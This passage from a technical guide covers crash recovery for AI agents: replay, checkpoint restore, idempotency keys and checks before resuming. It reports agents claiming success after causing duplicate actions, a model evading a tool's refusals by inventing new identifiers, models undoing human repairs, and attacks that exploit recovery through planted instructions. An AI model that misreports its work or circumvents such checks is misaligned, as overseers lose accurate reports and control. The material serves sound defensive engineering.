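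A checkpoint can also be impossible to restore. Inspect refuses a backup that contains certain special files, such as a program marked to run with its owner's permissions, so an agent can make a backup unusable by creating one in a saved folder. Inspect also never saves folders named `.cache`. A short test at the start of a run would miss such problems, so a team should also test checkpoints from late in the run.

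The best way to test a checkpoint is to restore it on another machine and compare the restored copy with the original. No published standard describes this test for agents, but the following procedure would work for the upgrade.

1. Halt the agent at a safe point. Record hashes of its files, the running processes, the installed software versions and the last log entry, then save the checkpoint and let the agent continue.
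2. Restore the checkpoint in a new sandbox with no network access and no credentials, and keep the pause request in force. Restored processes continue immediately, so the copy could otherwise push code or order a machine.
3. Compare the copy with the recorded values. The clock and the network connections will differ, but the files, processes and software within the recovery boundary should match.
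4. Run the test suite in the copy and compare the failures with a run on the original files. If the tests do not start, the checkpoint may lack something they need, such as a database server or a package installed outside the project.

A team that writes its own storage for LangGraph can run LangChain's conformance tests on the storage before using it. The tests can catch faults that produce no error message. For example, if the storage can't find an earlier checkpoint by its identifier, LangGraph may rebuild part of the saved conversation as empty.

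A model's replies vary anyway, so it is better to compare the text the harness would send to the model. That text should match exactly, apart from items such as the current time.

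## Resuming after a crash without repeating actions

After a crash, a new process can either rerun the agent's control code from the start, taking the results of finished steps from a log (replay), or restore a checkpoint and continue from there. With either method, the hard part is handling a tool call that was still open when the crash happened, such as the order for the test machine.

### Replaying recorded results

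Temporal, the workflow platform that Khan compared with agent frameworks, recovers from crashes by replay. Pydantic's *Durable Execution with Temporal*, a guide to running agents on the platform, describes a program as a workflow and a set of activities. The workflow contains the agent's loop and must take the same path whenever it gets the same inputs, so it can't read files or use the network. Model calls and most tool calls are activities, which don't have these restrictions, and Temporal's server stores the result of each one.

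Suppose the overnight upgrade has finished 40 model and tool calls when its process dies.

1. Temporal gives the run to another process, which starts the loop again from the original task.
2. When the loop reaches the first model call, Temporal returns the stored reply without contacting the model.
3. That reply contains the same tool call as before, and Temporal returns its stored result without running the tool.
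4. The loop passes through all 40 calls in this way. Call 41 has no stored result, so Temporal runs it.

The model's randomness does no harm here, because the model never has to produce a stored reply a second time.

Replay works only under certain conditions. Each activity needs a unique, stable name, and renaming an agent breaks its active runs. Temporal limits the data that passes between the loop and an activity to 2 MB, so a long test log has to go into separate storage. In the beta version of Pydantic's integration, an activity had 60 seconds to finish by default. The eight-minute test suite would exceed that limit, so the team would have to raise it.

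An activity that fails partway restarts from its beginning. If one activity orders the test machine and then emails the team, a crash between the two steps could cause it to order the machine twice. Smaller activities reduce this risk.

The most vocal advocates of replay are companies that sell it. Temporal's *Durable AI* promises agents that resume exactly where they left off after a failure. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) argues for Restate, another vendor. In one example, a tool must call a service, send an email and write to a database, but the process crashes after the email is sent. Resuming from a checkpoint taken before the tool started runs all three actions, repeating the service call and the email, whereas replay with a stored result for each completed action continues with the database write. Van Dongen also points out that a checkpoint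 library stops when the process it runs in crashes, so another program has to detect the crash and restart the run.

Software updates can also cause a resumed run to misread stored results. For example, a tool might rate risk from 0 to 10 in one version and from 0 to 100 in the next. If a run stored a 10 under the old version and resumes under the new one, the model will read the highest possible risk as a low one. To prevent this, Restate finishes each run on the version of the code that started it. Teams that restore checkpoints can do the same, but they have to record the version themselves.

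Khan, who sells neither DBOS nor LangGraph, tested DBOS, a replay engine that runs inside the developer's own program. He killed the process while it waited for an approval, after DBOS had stored the result of the first step. A new process finished the run, and the first step's effect happened only once. Responding to the approval took 2.9 to 5 times as long as with LangGraph's checkpoints. Khan did not test a crash at the most dangerous moment, after an effect happens but before DBOS stores its result.

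### Restoring a checkpoint

To restore a run, the new process loads the latest complete checkpoint and compares it with the separate log of effects, which may contain entries made after the checkpoint. It resolves any open calls and only then requests the next step from the model.

Restoring a snapshot suits code that wasn't written for replay. Khan explains that frameworks turned to snapshots because replay requires a deterministic program, while agent loops contain model calls. A snapshot can also bring back edited files and running programs, whereas replay returns the stored result of an edit without editing the file again. If the disk used for the upgrade is lost, a replayed loop would continue with a conversation about 40 converted files and a workspace that contains none of them. A team that uses replay therefore still needs a way to restore the workspace.

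The two methods differ most in how they treat work done after the last save. Suppose the last checkpoint is from 2:26, the agent ordered the machine at 2:38, and the crash came at 2:40. The conversation restored from the checkpoint doesn't include the order, so the model may write a new request for a machine. In a replay, the loop reads the stored reply from 2:38 and produces the same request as before. The matching request makes a repeated order easier to recognize, but it doesn't show whether the first order went through.

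### Four events and the gaps between them

An order involves four events. The harness logs what it intends to do, it sends the request, the company accepts the order, and the harness logs the result.

| When the crash comes | What the log contains | Does an order exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness logs the intent | Nothing | No |
| After logging, before sending | Intent | No |
| After sending, before acceptance | Intent | Not yet, but the request may still arrive |
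| After acceptance, before logging the result | Intent | Yes |
| After the harness logs the result | Intent and result | Yes |

The three crashes in the middle leave the same log, so the new process can't tell from it whether to send the request. If the harness never sent the request, the new process has to send it, but if the company has already accepted the order, it could deliver and bill for a second machine when the request is sent again.

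An extra log entry helps a little. *Agent libOS* distinguishes an intent that is only prepared from one whose sending may have begun. If the log shows that sending had not begun, the new process can safely drop or repeat the request. But the harness has to write the entry before it sends anything, so a crash just after the entry still leaves it unclear whether the request was sent. Jarmak points out that no design on the agent's side can remove the interval between an outside system accepting an operation and the agent recording it. Replay doesn't remove it either. According to Khan, Temporal may run an activity more than once and relies on the developer to protect outside effects with a key.

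Research on rollback recovery calls this the output commit problem. A program that recovers by returning to an earlier state can repeat its own computation, but it cannot take back anything it has sent to the outside world. So before it sends output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends it.

*Agent libOS* treats the outcome of such a call as unknown until there is evidence either way. A missing response, a timeout or a dead process never counts as evidence that nothing happened. In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, the allowance used by an action with an unknown outcome still counts as spent, so an agent with a budget for one test machine can't buy another while the first order is in doubt.

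### When checking first is not enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that asking the company whether the order exists, and repeating the order only if it does not, can fail when a request is late rather than lost.

Suppose an agent's request to place an order times out, and the service can't recognize a repeated request. The request may have been lost, or the service may still carry it out later. If the delay is longer than the agent would take to complete the task after a lost request, the agent sees the same things in both cases during that time, a timeout and then a company order list without the order. A method that always completes the task after a lost request must therefore send a second request within that time. It will also do so when the first request is only late, and the order will be placed twice.

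A known limit on the delay solves this. If the service carries out every request within Δ or not at all, the harness can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check the list. If the limit is two minutes and the list lags by one minute, the harness would check three minutes after the timeout. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li also measured how often models repeat actions, using 25,930 runs of nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services. When the action had happened but the response was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the request took effect 90 seconds late, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74 percent of runs, with no error to prompt a check.

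The way the agents waited before retrying did not prevent duplicates. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were giving the list time to catch up and counted that time from the error, but the request itself had not yet taken effect.

In further tests, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Software that waited up to an hour before checking completed 84 percent of runs without a duplicate, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted idempotency keys and the software attached them, it completed 94 percent of runs without a duplicate, and the average run took a minute and a half.

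Strong models repeated 13 percent of actions when they had no list to check and 28 percent when they had an up-to-date one, because without a list they usually asked the human operator. A list that omits late requests can therefore be worse than no list.

### Repeat, query, compensate or ask

The harness should settle every call of unknown outcome before the model continues. The table combines the rules in these papers.

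| What the harness knows | Action | In the overnight upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The request never left, or repeating it does no harm | Repeat it | Run the test suite again |
| The service accepts idempotency keys, and the first request carried one | Repeat the saved request with its original key | The company returns the first order instead of placing another |
| There are no keys, but the service has a reliable lookup and a known limit on delays | Wait, query, and repeat only if nothing happened | Search the company's orders after the limit has passed |
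| The effect happened, nobody wants it, and the service can reverse it | Compensate | Cancel the extra machine |
| The evidence is missing or contradictory | Ask a person | Someone calls the company |

Compensating means taking a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as issuing a refund. Temporal recommends preparing such an action for each step of a longer process. Compensation is a weaker remedy than avoiding the duplicate, since a refunded customer was still charged twice. It also requires proof that the effect happened. If the harness finds no order, cancels nothing and moves on, a late request can still create a machine that nobody is looking for. *KedgeFlow* therefore requires protection against late effects before either a repeat or a compensation.

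If the query does find a machine, the agent shouldn't start using it immediately, because it might belong to a plan that the team has since dropped. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes quarantining anything such a query finds until it passes the normal checks again.

Ordinary code, rather than the model, should apply these rules, because a model's choice can depend on irrelevant details. In *RetryBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose "retry" less often when it came first in the list of options. Retries hidden in a client library are worse. In Li's tests, a library that automatically repeated failed requests cut the share of runs without missing or duplicate actions from 72 to 50 percent. The team should switch off such retries for any tool that has effects.

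### Idempotency keys and requests that change

An idempotency key helps only if the second request carries the same key as the first, but a restored agent may rewrite the request with a different key.

*ACRFence*, from March 2026, tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The agent made a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. It paid twice in all 10 trials where a crash after the transfer sent it back to an earlier checkpoint, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

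In a second experiment, an agent used a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, the agent had the approval again and no memory of having used it. It was then told to delete another customer's data, and the deletion succeeded in both attempts because the service checked only the approval's signature. When the service also kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

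*ACRFence* proposes a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record. If the two mean the same thing, the program would return the old result without repeating the action. If they differ, it would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. Nobody had implemented this defence when the paper appeared, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

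Newer models handle keys much better as long as they can still see the failed call. When Li gave every service a key option, models used it in 98 percent of runs with faults. Of the agents that then repeated a late request, 432 reused the original key and caused no duplicates. Two made up a new key, one by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of those led to a duplicate. The results probably differ from those in *ACRFence* largely because Li's agents could still read the old key in the conversation, while a restore to an earlier checkpoint removes it.

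A model that sees the old key may still repeat an action under a new one. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) gave a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, a tool that stored results under identifiers the model chose. Harm followed in 6 of 17 recoveries without the tool and in 7 of 17 when every change had to go through it. In a variant with identifiers set in advance, the tool refused three repeats, and the model got around each refusal by using a new identifier. The paper also cites a study in which models changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

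Their main study shows that these problems can occur without a crash. They examined recorded failures in which an agent's own code stopped with an error after making some of its changes, and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. Harm followed in 30 of 143 cases, and the rate was about a quarter after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Most of the models were from before 2026. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated an action. In the other ten, which an idempotency key cannot prevent, the agent either deleted data it should have left alone, such as a shopping cart that existed before the run (four cases), or did something new and wrong (six cases).

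A team might instead compute the key from the contents of the request, so that equal requests get equal keys. Trofimov and Novikov checked this against the same 30 cases. Such a key would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them, depending on how strict the comparison was. But it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, most of them harmless, for example when an agent had emptied a cart and needed to add the same product again. If the upgrade needed two identical test machines, such a key would block the request for the second.

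The key should therefore come from the logged intent. Since the log holds both the key and the arguments, the harness can resend the saved request after a crash without calling the model. The request must also stay the same, because some services, including the payments company Stripe, reject a reused key if the request details differ. If the model supplies a key, the harness replaces it. On a replay platform, the key must exist before the activity starts, because code inside the activity would generate a new one on each attempt.

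Jarmak gives `run-42/step-9` as an example of a key, with enough added detail to distinguish different work. That detail matters because, after a restore, the agent may take a different path and its new ninth step may be unrelated to the old one. The harness should also settle the old order before the model can plan a new one. Otherwise the model's second request would count as a new intent, with a new key that the company has never received.

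### Six properties of a correct resume

In *Resume Means Resume*, from August 2026, Khan states what a developer should be able to expect when a framework resumes a run.

| Khan's name | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded state |
| Effect exactly-once | The effect of a finished step does not happen again |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately goes back and answers differently, the new branch follows the new answer |
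| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed state |
| Consume-once | One approval counts only once, even if it arrives several times |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same records make the same decisions |

A computer-checked proof shows that a reference design can satisfy all six together. Khan also requires that a run eventually finish, because otherwise a framework that refused every resume would pass.

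He also proves that fork determinism and consume-once conflict unless the message shows whether it is a retry or a new branch. Suppose an approval arrives a second time with the same answer. The framework must do nothing if the network duplicated the message, but it must act if a person deliberately went back to start a new branch. If the message is identical in both cases, any response will be wrong in one of them.

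Khan tested five frameworks, in versions installed in July 2026: AutoGen AgentChat, CrewAI, LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and pydantic-graph. As in *Stop Means Stop*, most tests ran plain functions instead of a language model. Many also recorded each effect outside the framework. Some tests simulated a crash with an error, and others killed the process with SIGKILL. In the SIGKILL tests, the program signaled when it had reached the chosen point, so killing it there did not depend on lucky timing. A new process then resumed the run, and Khan counted the effects.

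In one test, **LangGraph** reran a completed step after its process was killed, even though it had saved the step's result, so the step's effect happened twice. According to its documentation, LangGraph stores these results so that "you don't re-run the successful nodes", and it did reuse the results of completed steps after a pause for approval. Khan then killed a two-step workflow after each of its five saves. Each of the first four kills led to repeated work, and the fifth came after the run had finished.

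LangGraph also reused an earlier approval when someone returned to the point where they had given it and rejected the action instead. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. A supervisor that went back to withdraw an approval for the test machine could therefore trigger another order. LangGraph also saved malformed state without reporting an error.

**CrewAI** did not keep the promise in its documentation to resume "without re-running completed work". It saved a checkpoint after the first method finished, and then the second method failed. After the restore, the first method ran again. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the initial values, so the state looked correct, and only the outside record showed two effects. If the method had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice, but the program's state would have shown one payment. Killing the process had the same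 result in every repetition.

The other three had fewer problems. LlamaIndex repeats the start of a step that waits for a person, as its documentation warns. pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash during a step, which prevents duplicate actions but loses the run. AutoGen repeated nothing after a restore and rejected damaged state with an error. These results don't measure how often such failures occur in real use, and later versions may behave differently.

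### One approval and many processes

LangGraph handles a repeated approval correctly if the copies arrive one after another. If two processes deliver the same approval at the same time, both carry out the action. This happened in all ten repetitions on the author's machine. The upgrade could run twice this way if someone clicks "approve" twice, or if a restarted supervisor resends an approval because it can't determine whether the first copy arrived.

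Khan increased the number of processes to 16. Across 400 runs, the approved action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. When 16 processes started together, all 16 carried out the action in every run, with both databases he tried.

Actions are duplicated because LangGraph does not reliably record an approval as used until the action has finished. Until then, other processes can read the approval as unused and start the same action. Slower actions leave more time for this to happen. When the action took two seconds, four processes that arrived within one second of each other all carried it out. Renting a machine through a slow outside service could take much longer, leaving more time for duplicates.

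The repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it acts. The database accepts only one claim, so the first process continues and the others get an error. Khan's first version failed because it made the claim when LangGraph saved the approval, and the action was already running by then. The second version makes the claim when the process reads the saved state. In each of ten runs on each database, the action happened exactly once. It also happened exactly once when the two processes ran on different machines.

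Khan's package REMIT includes the repair, but developers have to switch it on. LangGraph uses the same function to inspect a paused run and to resume it, so inspecting the run would use up the approval unless the inspecting program sets a specific option. REMIT can also make LangGraph use changed answers and reject malformed state. Khan does not demonstrate a repair for the work that LangGraph repeats after its process is killed, so developers still need their own log and keys to guard against repeated effects.

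### Repairing the conversation

After a crash, the saved conversation may end with a tool call that has no result. Model providers generally reject such a conversation because they expect a result for every call. Deleting the call would make the conversation acceptable, but it would also remove the model's only sign that it had tried, for example, to order a machine.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that keeps calls and answers matched during normal operation. If the rules forbid a call or a person declines it, the conversation still gets a message that says so. Every call that runs needs a start entry and an end entry in the record. A crash during a call leaves a start entry without an end entry, and the restarted harness can search for such entries.

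1. Find every tool call in the conversation without a matching result. Several calls may be open if the model made them in parallel, and each needs its own answer.
2. If the effect log contains the result, copy it into the conversation.
3. If repeating the call is harmless, run it again or report that the crash interrupted it. For the test suite, the message might be: "The machine restarted after five minutes. No test results are available."
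4. For any other call, settle the outcome first and then report what the harness found, for example that the company has confirmed one machine.
5. If the outcome is still unknown, say so, and keep the tool blocked for this action until someone has settled it.

If the crash cut off the model's reply in the middle of a tool call, the harness can discard that reply, as long as it runs tools only after a reply is complete. In every case, the harness should mark any messages it inserts as its own, so that they aren't mistaken for real tool output in a later inspection.

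The harness should never report an unknown outcome as a failure, since the model would then have good reason to try again. It should also not overstate its protection against repeated actions. In one of Li's tests, the software told the model that it would check before allowing any repeat, but the check could not detect a request that had yet to take effect. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator in only 3 percent of runs with late requests, down from 12 percent, and duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent.

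The supervisor should keep its own list of unsettled calls and show it to the team, because the agent's final report is not enough. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate.

### Killing the agent at every step

A team can test its recovery with a scripted agent and a fake rental company that keeps its own list of orders. The harness pauses at a chosen point and signals the test program, which kills the harness with SIGKILL. The supervisor then restarts the agent and lets it finish. Each of the five rows in the crash table gives one point at which to kill the harness. A sixth kill should come during recovery, because a machine that has crashed once may well crash again.

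After each run, the company's list should contain exactly one order. Two orders mean the agent repeated the action, and none means the recovery was too cautious and lost it. The count has to come from the company's list because the agent's state can look correct even when the number of orders is wrong, as CrewAI's did. Some runs should also delay the company's response or deliver the same request to the company twice.

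Killing the process at random times is a poor substitute for killing it at chosen points. If the gap between acceptance and logging lasts 50 milliseconds in a ten-minute cycle, a random kill lands in it about once in 12,000 attempts, so 300 random kills would probably all miss it.

Suppose the team performs 300 chosen kills and finds no duplicates. If each kill had a probability p of causing one, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, but not that it is zero. Fewer trials give a much weaker limit. Khan saw no violations in 40 runs with live models, and by his slightly more cautious formula the true rate could still be as high as 9 percent.

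The 1 percent limit applies to the test's mixture of kills as a whole. If the team spreads 300 kills evenly over six points, each point gets 50 and its limit is about 6 percent. It makes sense to place most of the kills in the gap between acceptance and logging, where a duplicate is most likely. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean kills, which a scripted agent can perform without paid model calls.

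## Checking that a restored agent may safely continue

A supervisor can restore a checkpoint without error and still end up with an agent that should not continue. The restored parts may come from different moments, and restoring them does not undo changes outside the agent. If the overnight upgrade returns to its state at 2:26, the order from 2:38 still stands, and a colleague may have changed the repository since.

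*Safe to Resume?* (Wu et al., August 2026) defines execution continuity as the requirement that everything an agent carries across a recovery, including its decisions, assumptions and record of effects, fit together as it would in some uninterrupted run that followed the rules. A recovery can violate this requirement in two ways. It can produce a state that no such run could reach, such as a test result attached to an untested file. It can also produce a reachable state but let the agent take a step that no such run would allow, such as reusing a one-time approval.

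### Five ways to break continuity

Wu and colleagues describe five failures, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | The checkpoint omits something the run needs | The restored conversation records that a deployment file passed validation, but the system has rebuilt the file from an old template |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | The checkpoint has all the parts, but from different moments | The conversation dates from after a test, and the file from before the patch |
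| External state mismatch | Restored assumptions no longer hold | The agent sends confidential documents to a saved list of employees, one of whom has left |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | A repeated step turns out differently, and earlier safeguards do not carry over | A random sample of tests finds a defect, the agent crashes before saving the result, and the next sample misses the defect |
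| Unrecorded external effects | The restore erases the record of something the agent did | The agent creates a login credential, forgets it in the crash and creates another, while the old one stays active |

The researchers turned three of these failures into attacks. In Hermes, a general-purpose agent, a clean malware scan result became attached to the files as they were before the cleanup, and the agent released them as verified. In Cline, a forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox took effect on a real one. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments. The attackers controlled something the agent relied on, such as its instructions or an outside service, and used it to provoke an ordinary failure and recovery. An accidental failure at the wrong moment could have much the same result.

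### How five systems did in the test

To find out how common the failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, on each of five systems. A group of model-driven programs recorded every run, worked out which steps depended on which earlier states, and flagged possible failures. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, using the system's own mechanism, to see whether the failures occurred. The table gives the share of each system's 347 runs that had each failure.

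| System | Missing state | Mismatched parts | Outdated outside facts | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

The pattern largely follows each system's recovery boundary. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save the files, but the state they do save comes from a single moment. Hermes and Cline restore files, which then have to match the conversation. In Hermes they often don't, because it restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. E2B's full snapshots prevent both missing files and mismatches inside the sandbox. The figures are not a ranking, because the systems save at different times. For example, CrewAI's checkpoints contained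 no outdated facts about the outside world because CrewAI saved them at the start of a task, before the agent had learned any such facts.

These percentages measure opportunities for harm. Wu and colleagues defined security relevance broadly, counting any state that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. But a manual check found few detection errors, and the researchers produced a working attack from all 30 findings they tried to exploit with malicious instructions. Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks used outside services, so a run that orders machines would be more exposed to them.

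Saving at a better moment does not solve this. A separate test forced a failure between the effect and the saving of progress in 96 workflows with payments, messages or changes to resources. Recovery repeated or skipped an effect in 90 workflows when the agent acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved before acting. Preventing these errors requires something beyond the checkpoint, such as a lasting record of effects or an idempotency key.

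Vague wording in the saved state also causes problems. The researchers found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on when they are read, most often "now" (222) and "current state" (178). If the upgrade's plan says "test against the current main branch", the agent will test against a different version after the restore. The plan should name the commit instead. It should also state the next step and what counts as success, because replays diverged more when the saved state did not specify them.

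### Choosing a place to continue from

The newest checkpoint is not always the right one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A and then an experimental edit as checkpoint B. The edit fails a required check, and later a tool call fails too. Restoring checkpoint B would bring back the rejected edit. In the paper's design, the system looks for the newest state that current evidence still supports and chooses the next action together with it. The system can also refuse to continue, for example when checkpoint A is still valid but an unsettled outside call rules out any retry.

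A test of this used real files and text written by a model. In 20 pairs of runs, a rule that always used the newest checkpoint restored the rejected version every time, while the proposed rule always restored the approved one. All 40 runs still ended with a valid document because the model repaired whatever it was given, so a team that checked only the final result would have missed the wrong choice. That did no harm here, but if the upgrade resumed from a checkpoint saved after the agent had deleted failing tests, the test suite would pass and the damage could remain.

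In another experiment, some runs had expired evidence for a checkpoint or an unresolved outside effect. The system continued in all 12 runs where the rules required it to and stopped in all 24 where they did not allow it to continue. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and the evidence themselves, so these scores show that the software followed its instructions, but not that it could recognize a bad checkpoint without them. The file experiment and the permission experiment also used separate programs, which nobody has yet combined.

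Going back is harder when later work depends on the part that failed. Suppose a scheduling agent searches three calendars for a free time and sends invitations, but the search turns out to have used outdated data. The system can return to the search without any technical error, but the invitations may name a time that the new search does not find. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a local return only if the system knows exactly which subtask failed and has a checkpoint for that subtask. In addition, no finished later work may have used the subtask's output, and the return may not go back past an effect that the rules treat as irreversible. If any condition fails, DART restarts the whole task.

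In scheduling runs that failed after work had been committed, DART needed to repeat one action, while a full restart repeated a median of 29. Returning to the start of the failed subtask never worked in those runs, and neither did a checkpoint restore built on LangGraph. Of 47 recoveries across five kinds of task, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and an audit found no unsafe approvals or needless blocks. Yang and colleagues had defined the subtasks, their outputs and their effects in advance, which is much easier when an agent fills in a booking form than when it writes code. They also treat a full restart as always safe, but restarting the upgrade could lead the agent to order a second machine.

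Zheng and colleagues, who gave the earlier school laptop example, use a checker to decide whether a change to a run is safe, including returning to a checkpoint, splitting into branches or merging branches. The checker lists every way the task could still finish within the rules, then removes any that could leave the agent unable to reach a result that someone still requires. If none remain, it rejects the change and returns a proof that no set of rules could make it safe.

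Checking each plan separately is not enough, as one of their cases shows. A normal release needs approval before deployment, while an emergency release deploys first and files a report afterward. A change to the run requires both to remain possible. But if the agent may deploy at once, the normal release can't get approval in time, and if it has to wait for approval, the emergency release becomes impossible. The checker therefore rejects the change, although each plan is safe alone.

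To give an exact answer, the checker needs a record that the agent cannot edit, with four kinds of information: the task's structure and required results, which calls refer to the same action, what has already been authorized and done, and which rules apply to calls that overlap the change. Zheng and colleagues prove that leaving out any of these can make the answer wrong. Proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, cover the core of the checker. The checker passed its 19 tests and took at most 54 milliseconds on accepted cases with up to 128 possible results, but these tests did not measure agents at work. The checker also needs a list of the possible calls and their order, which nobody can write for every command of a coding agent. A team might be able to write one for the few calls that matter most, such as approvals, orders and releases.

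*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself choose where to return, so it needs no such list. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for the earlier points it can return to, picks one and writes a note about what it tried and what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and the files to that point and adds the note. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2 percent when it carried on after a failed check, 78.0 percent when it restarted with notes from earlier attempts, and 87.8 percent with AgentRewind.

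The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Success fell to 43.9 percent when the conversation was restored but the files were not, and to 51.2 percent without the note. Both results are worse than never going back at all, which is good evidence that a mismatched restore does damage even without an attacker.

However, a checking program helped the agent decide when to return by telling it, after each submission, the first requirement it had failed. An overnight run may have nothing comparable. Zhuang and colleagues' method also restores only files. It doesn't change running programs, outside services or, if the workspace is itself a Git repository, the commit history. The upgrade's files could return to their 2:26 state while the repository still listed commits from 2:35.

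| Proposal | What it decides | What the team must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Liu | Which saved state and next action the rules allow, if any | Checks and rules for each kind of failure | Damage that the checks do not detect |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether one subtask can go back while later work stays | Reviewed boundaries and effects for every subtask | Failures that give no signal |
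| Zheng and colleagues | Whether a change keeps every required result possible | The possible calls, their order and the policy | Faults in the files or the conversation |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Which earlier point looks most promising | Matching copies of conversation and files, and a way to check results | Effects outside the files |

For the upgrade, it is probably best to let the agent propose a checkpoint and let ordinary code reject it if necessary. The agent can report which approach failed, and the code can check the proposal against the record of effects and the conditions attached to each approval.

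### Checks before release

No standard lists the checks that a restored agent should pass. The order below draws on the failures described above. The supervisor runs the checks while the agent is still paused and the effect gate is closed.

1. **Load the checkpoint without taking a step.** *Relic* (2026), a system for groups of agents, does this and compares fingerprints of the plan, the sources, the model and the budget with the saved ones. It rejects the checkpoint if they differ. For the upgrade, this would catch a provider that had replaced the model overnight, provided that the model's recorded identity had changed.
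2. **Compare the files with the log.** Each file should match the version that the log gives for the moment of the checkpoint. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery, distinguishes failures before, during and after a change. If a script that renames a function in 200 files never started, the agent can run it. If it stopped after 120 files, someone has to reconcile the two halves or go back to the last commit. If it finished and only the confirmation got lost, the supervisor can check the files.
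3. **Renew the credentials** and test them with a harmless read, as after any long pause.
4. **Recheck approvals and test results.** A test result counts only for the commit it was obtained on, so if the commit has changed, the tests have to run again. For an approval, the supervisor compares the stored conditions with the present ones. It should also check the values that the tool will actually use, since LangGraph can reuse an earlier answer, as Khan found.
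5. **Read the current state of outside services.** For the upgrade, these are the rental company's orders, the main branch and the issue tracker. The supervisor notes when each answer arrived, because the answers can go out of date too.

If a check fails, the supervisor should keep the agent paused until it has repaired the problem or chosen another checkpoint. If the only problem is missing information, such as the status of an order, the supervisor can let the agent continue but block the one action that depends on that information.

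### What to tell the model

The model then needs a message about the crash, because its conversation contains no record of it. The best evidence on what to write comes from *SecondChance*, which resumed 12 models from 129 points just after an agent had made a mistake. Without help, the models corrected about 2 percent of the mistakes. Telling them that something was wrong, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. When the message explained what the action had changed and how to repair it, they corrected 11 percent. With that message, the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 43 percent, up from 21 percent.

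These rates are low partly because some of the mistakes could not be repaired. The test also covered mistakes, not crashes. Still, the result suggests that a good message states the consequences and the next step, rather than just saying "you were interrupted, please continue". For the upgrade, it might read as follows.

> This is an automatic message from the supervisor, sent on December 5 at 7:10 a.m. The machine crashed at 2:40 a.m. The supervisor has restored this conversation and the workspace to 2:26 a.m., so neither includes your later work. According to the log, you edited `client.py` and `retry.py` after 2:26 and started the test suite at 2:35. The supervisor has saved the edits as `recovered.patch`, but the crash ended the test run before it gave a result. At 2:38 you sent an order for one test machine, which the rental company has not yet confirmed or refused. Do not order a machine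 or ask another agent to order one. The ordering tool will stay blocked until the supervisor has an answer. At 6:02 a colleague added commit `4f2a` to the main branch. It affects four files that you have already converted, and your last passing test run, on commit `91c7`, does not cover it. Merge `4f2a` into your branch. If it conflicts with your work, stop and report the conflict. Otherwise, review `recovered.patch` and apply the parts that are still correct. Then run the full test suite and fix any failures before you convert more files.

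The message gives times and commits instead of words like "recently" or "the latest version", for the reason Wu and colleagues found. It also separates what the log proves from what is still unknown. Ordinary code can fill in almost all of the message from the log and the checks. The instructions under "Next" need more judgment, so a person or a second model could draft them.

The model may not follow even a clear message. In one part of *SecondChance*, the researchers repaired the mistake themselves before the model resumed, and in 20 of 180 runs the model undid the repair at least once. The supervisor should therefore keep the ordering tool blocked in code and compare the files again after the first few steps.

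### When to discard a checkpoint

A supervisor should give up on a checkpoint if its parts do not match and the log cannot be used to reconcile them, if it contains work that a check has rejected, or if finished work elsewhere depends on what the restore would remove. A checkpoint can also be too old. *NORA* (2026), a research agent, gives the example of treating checkpoints as stale after 24 hours. A fixed limit is easy to apply but crude, because the upgrade's checkpoint could be out of date within four hours if a colleague merges a large change, while a checkpoint for a repository that nobody else touches may be usable for a week.

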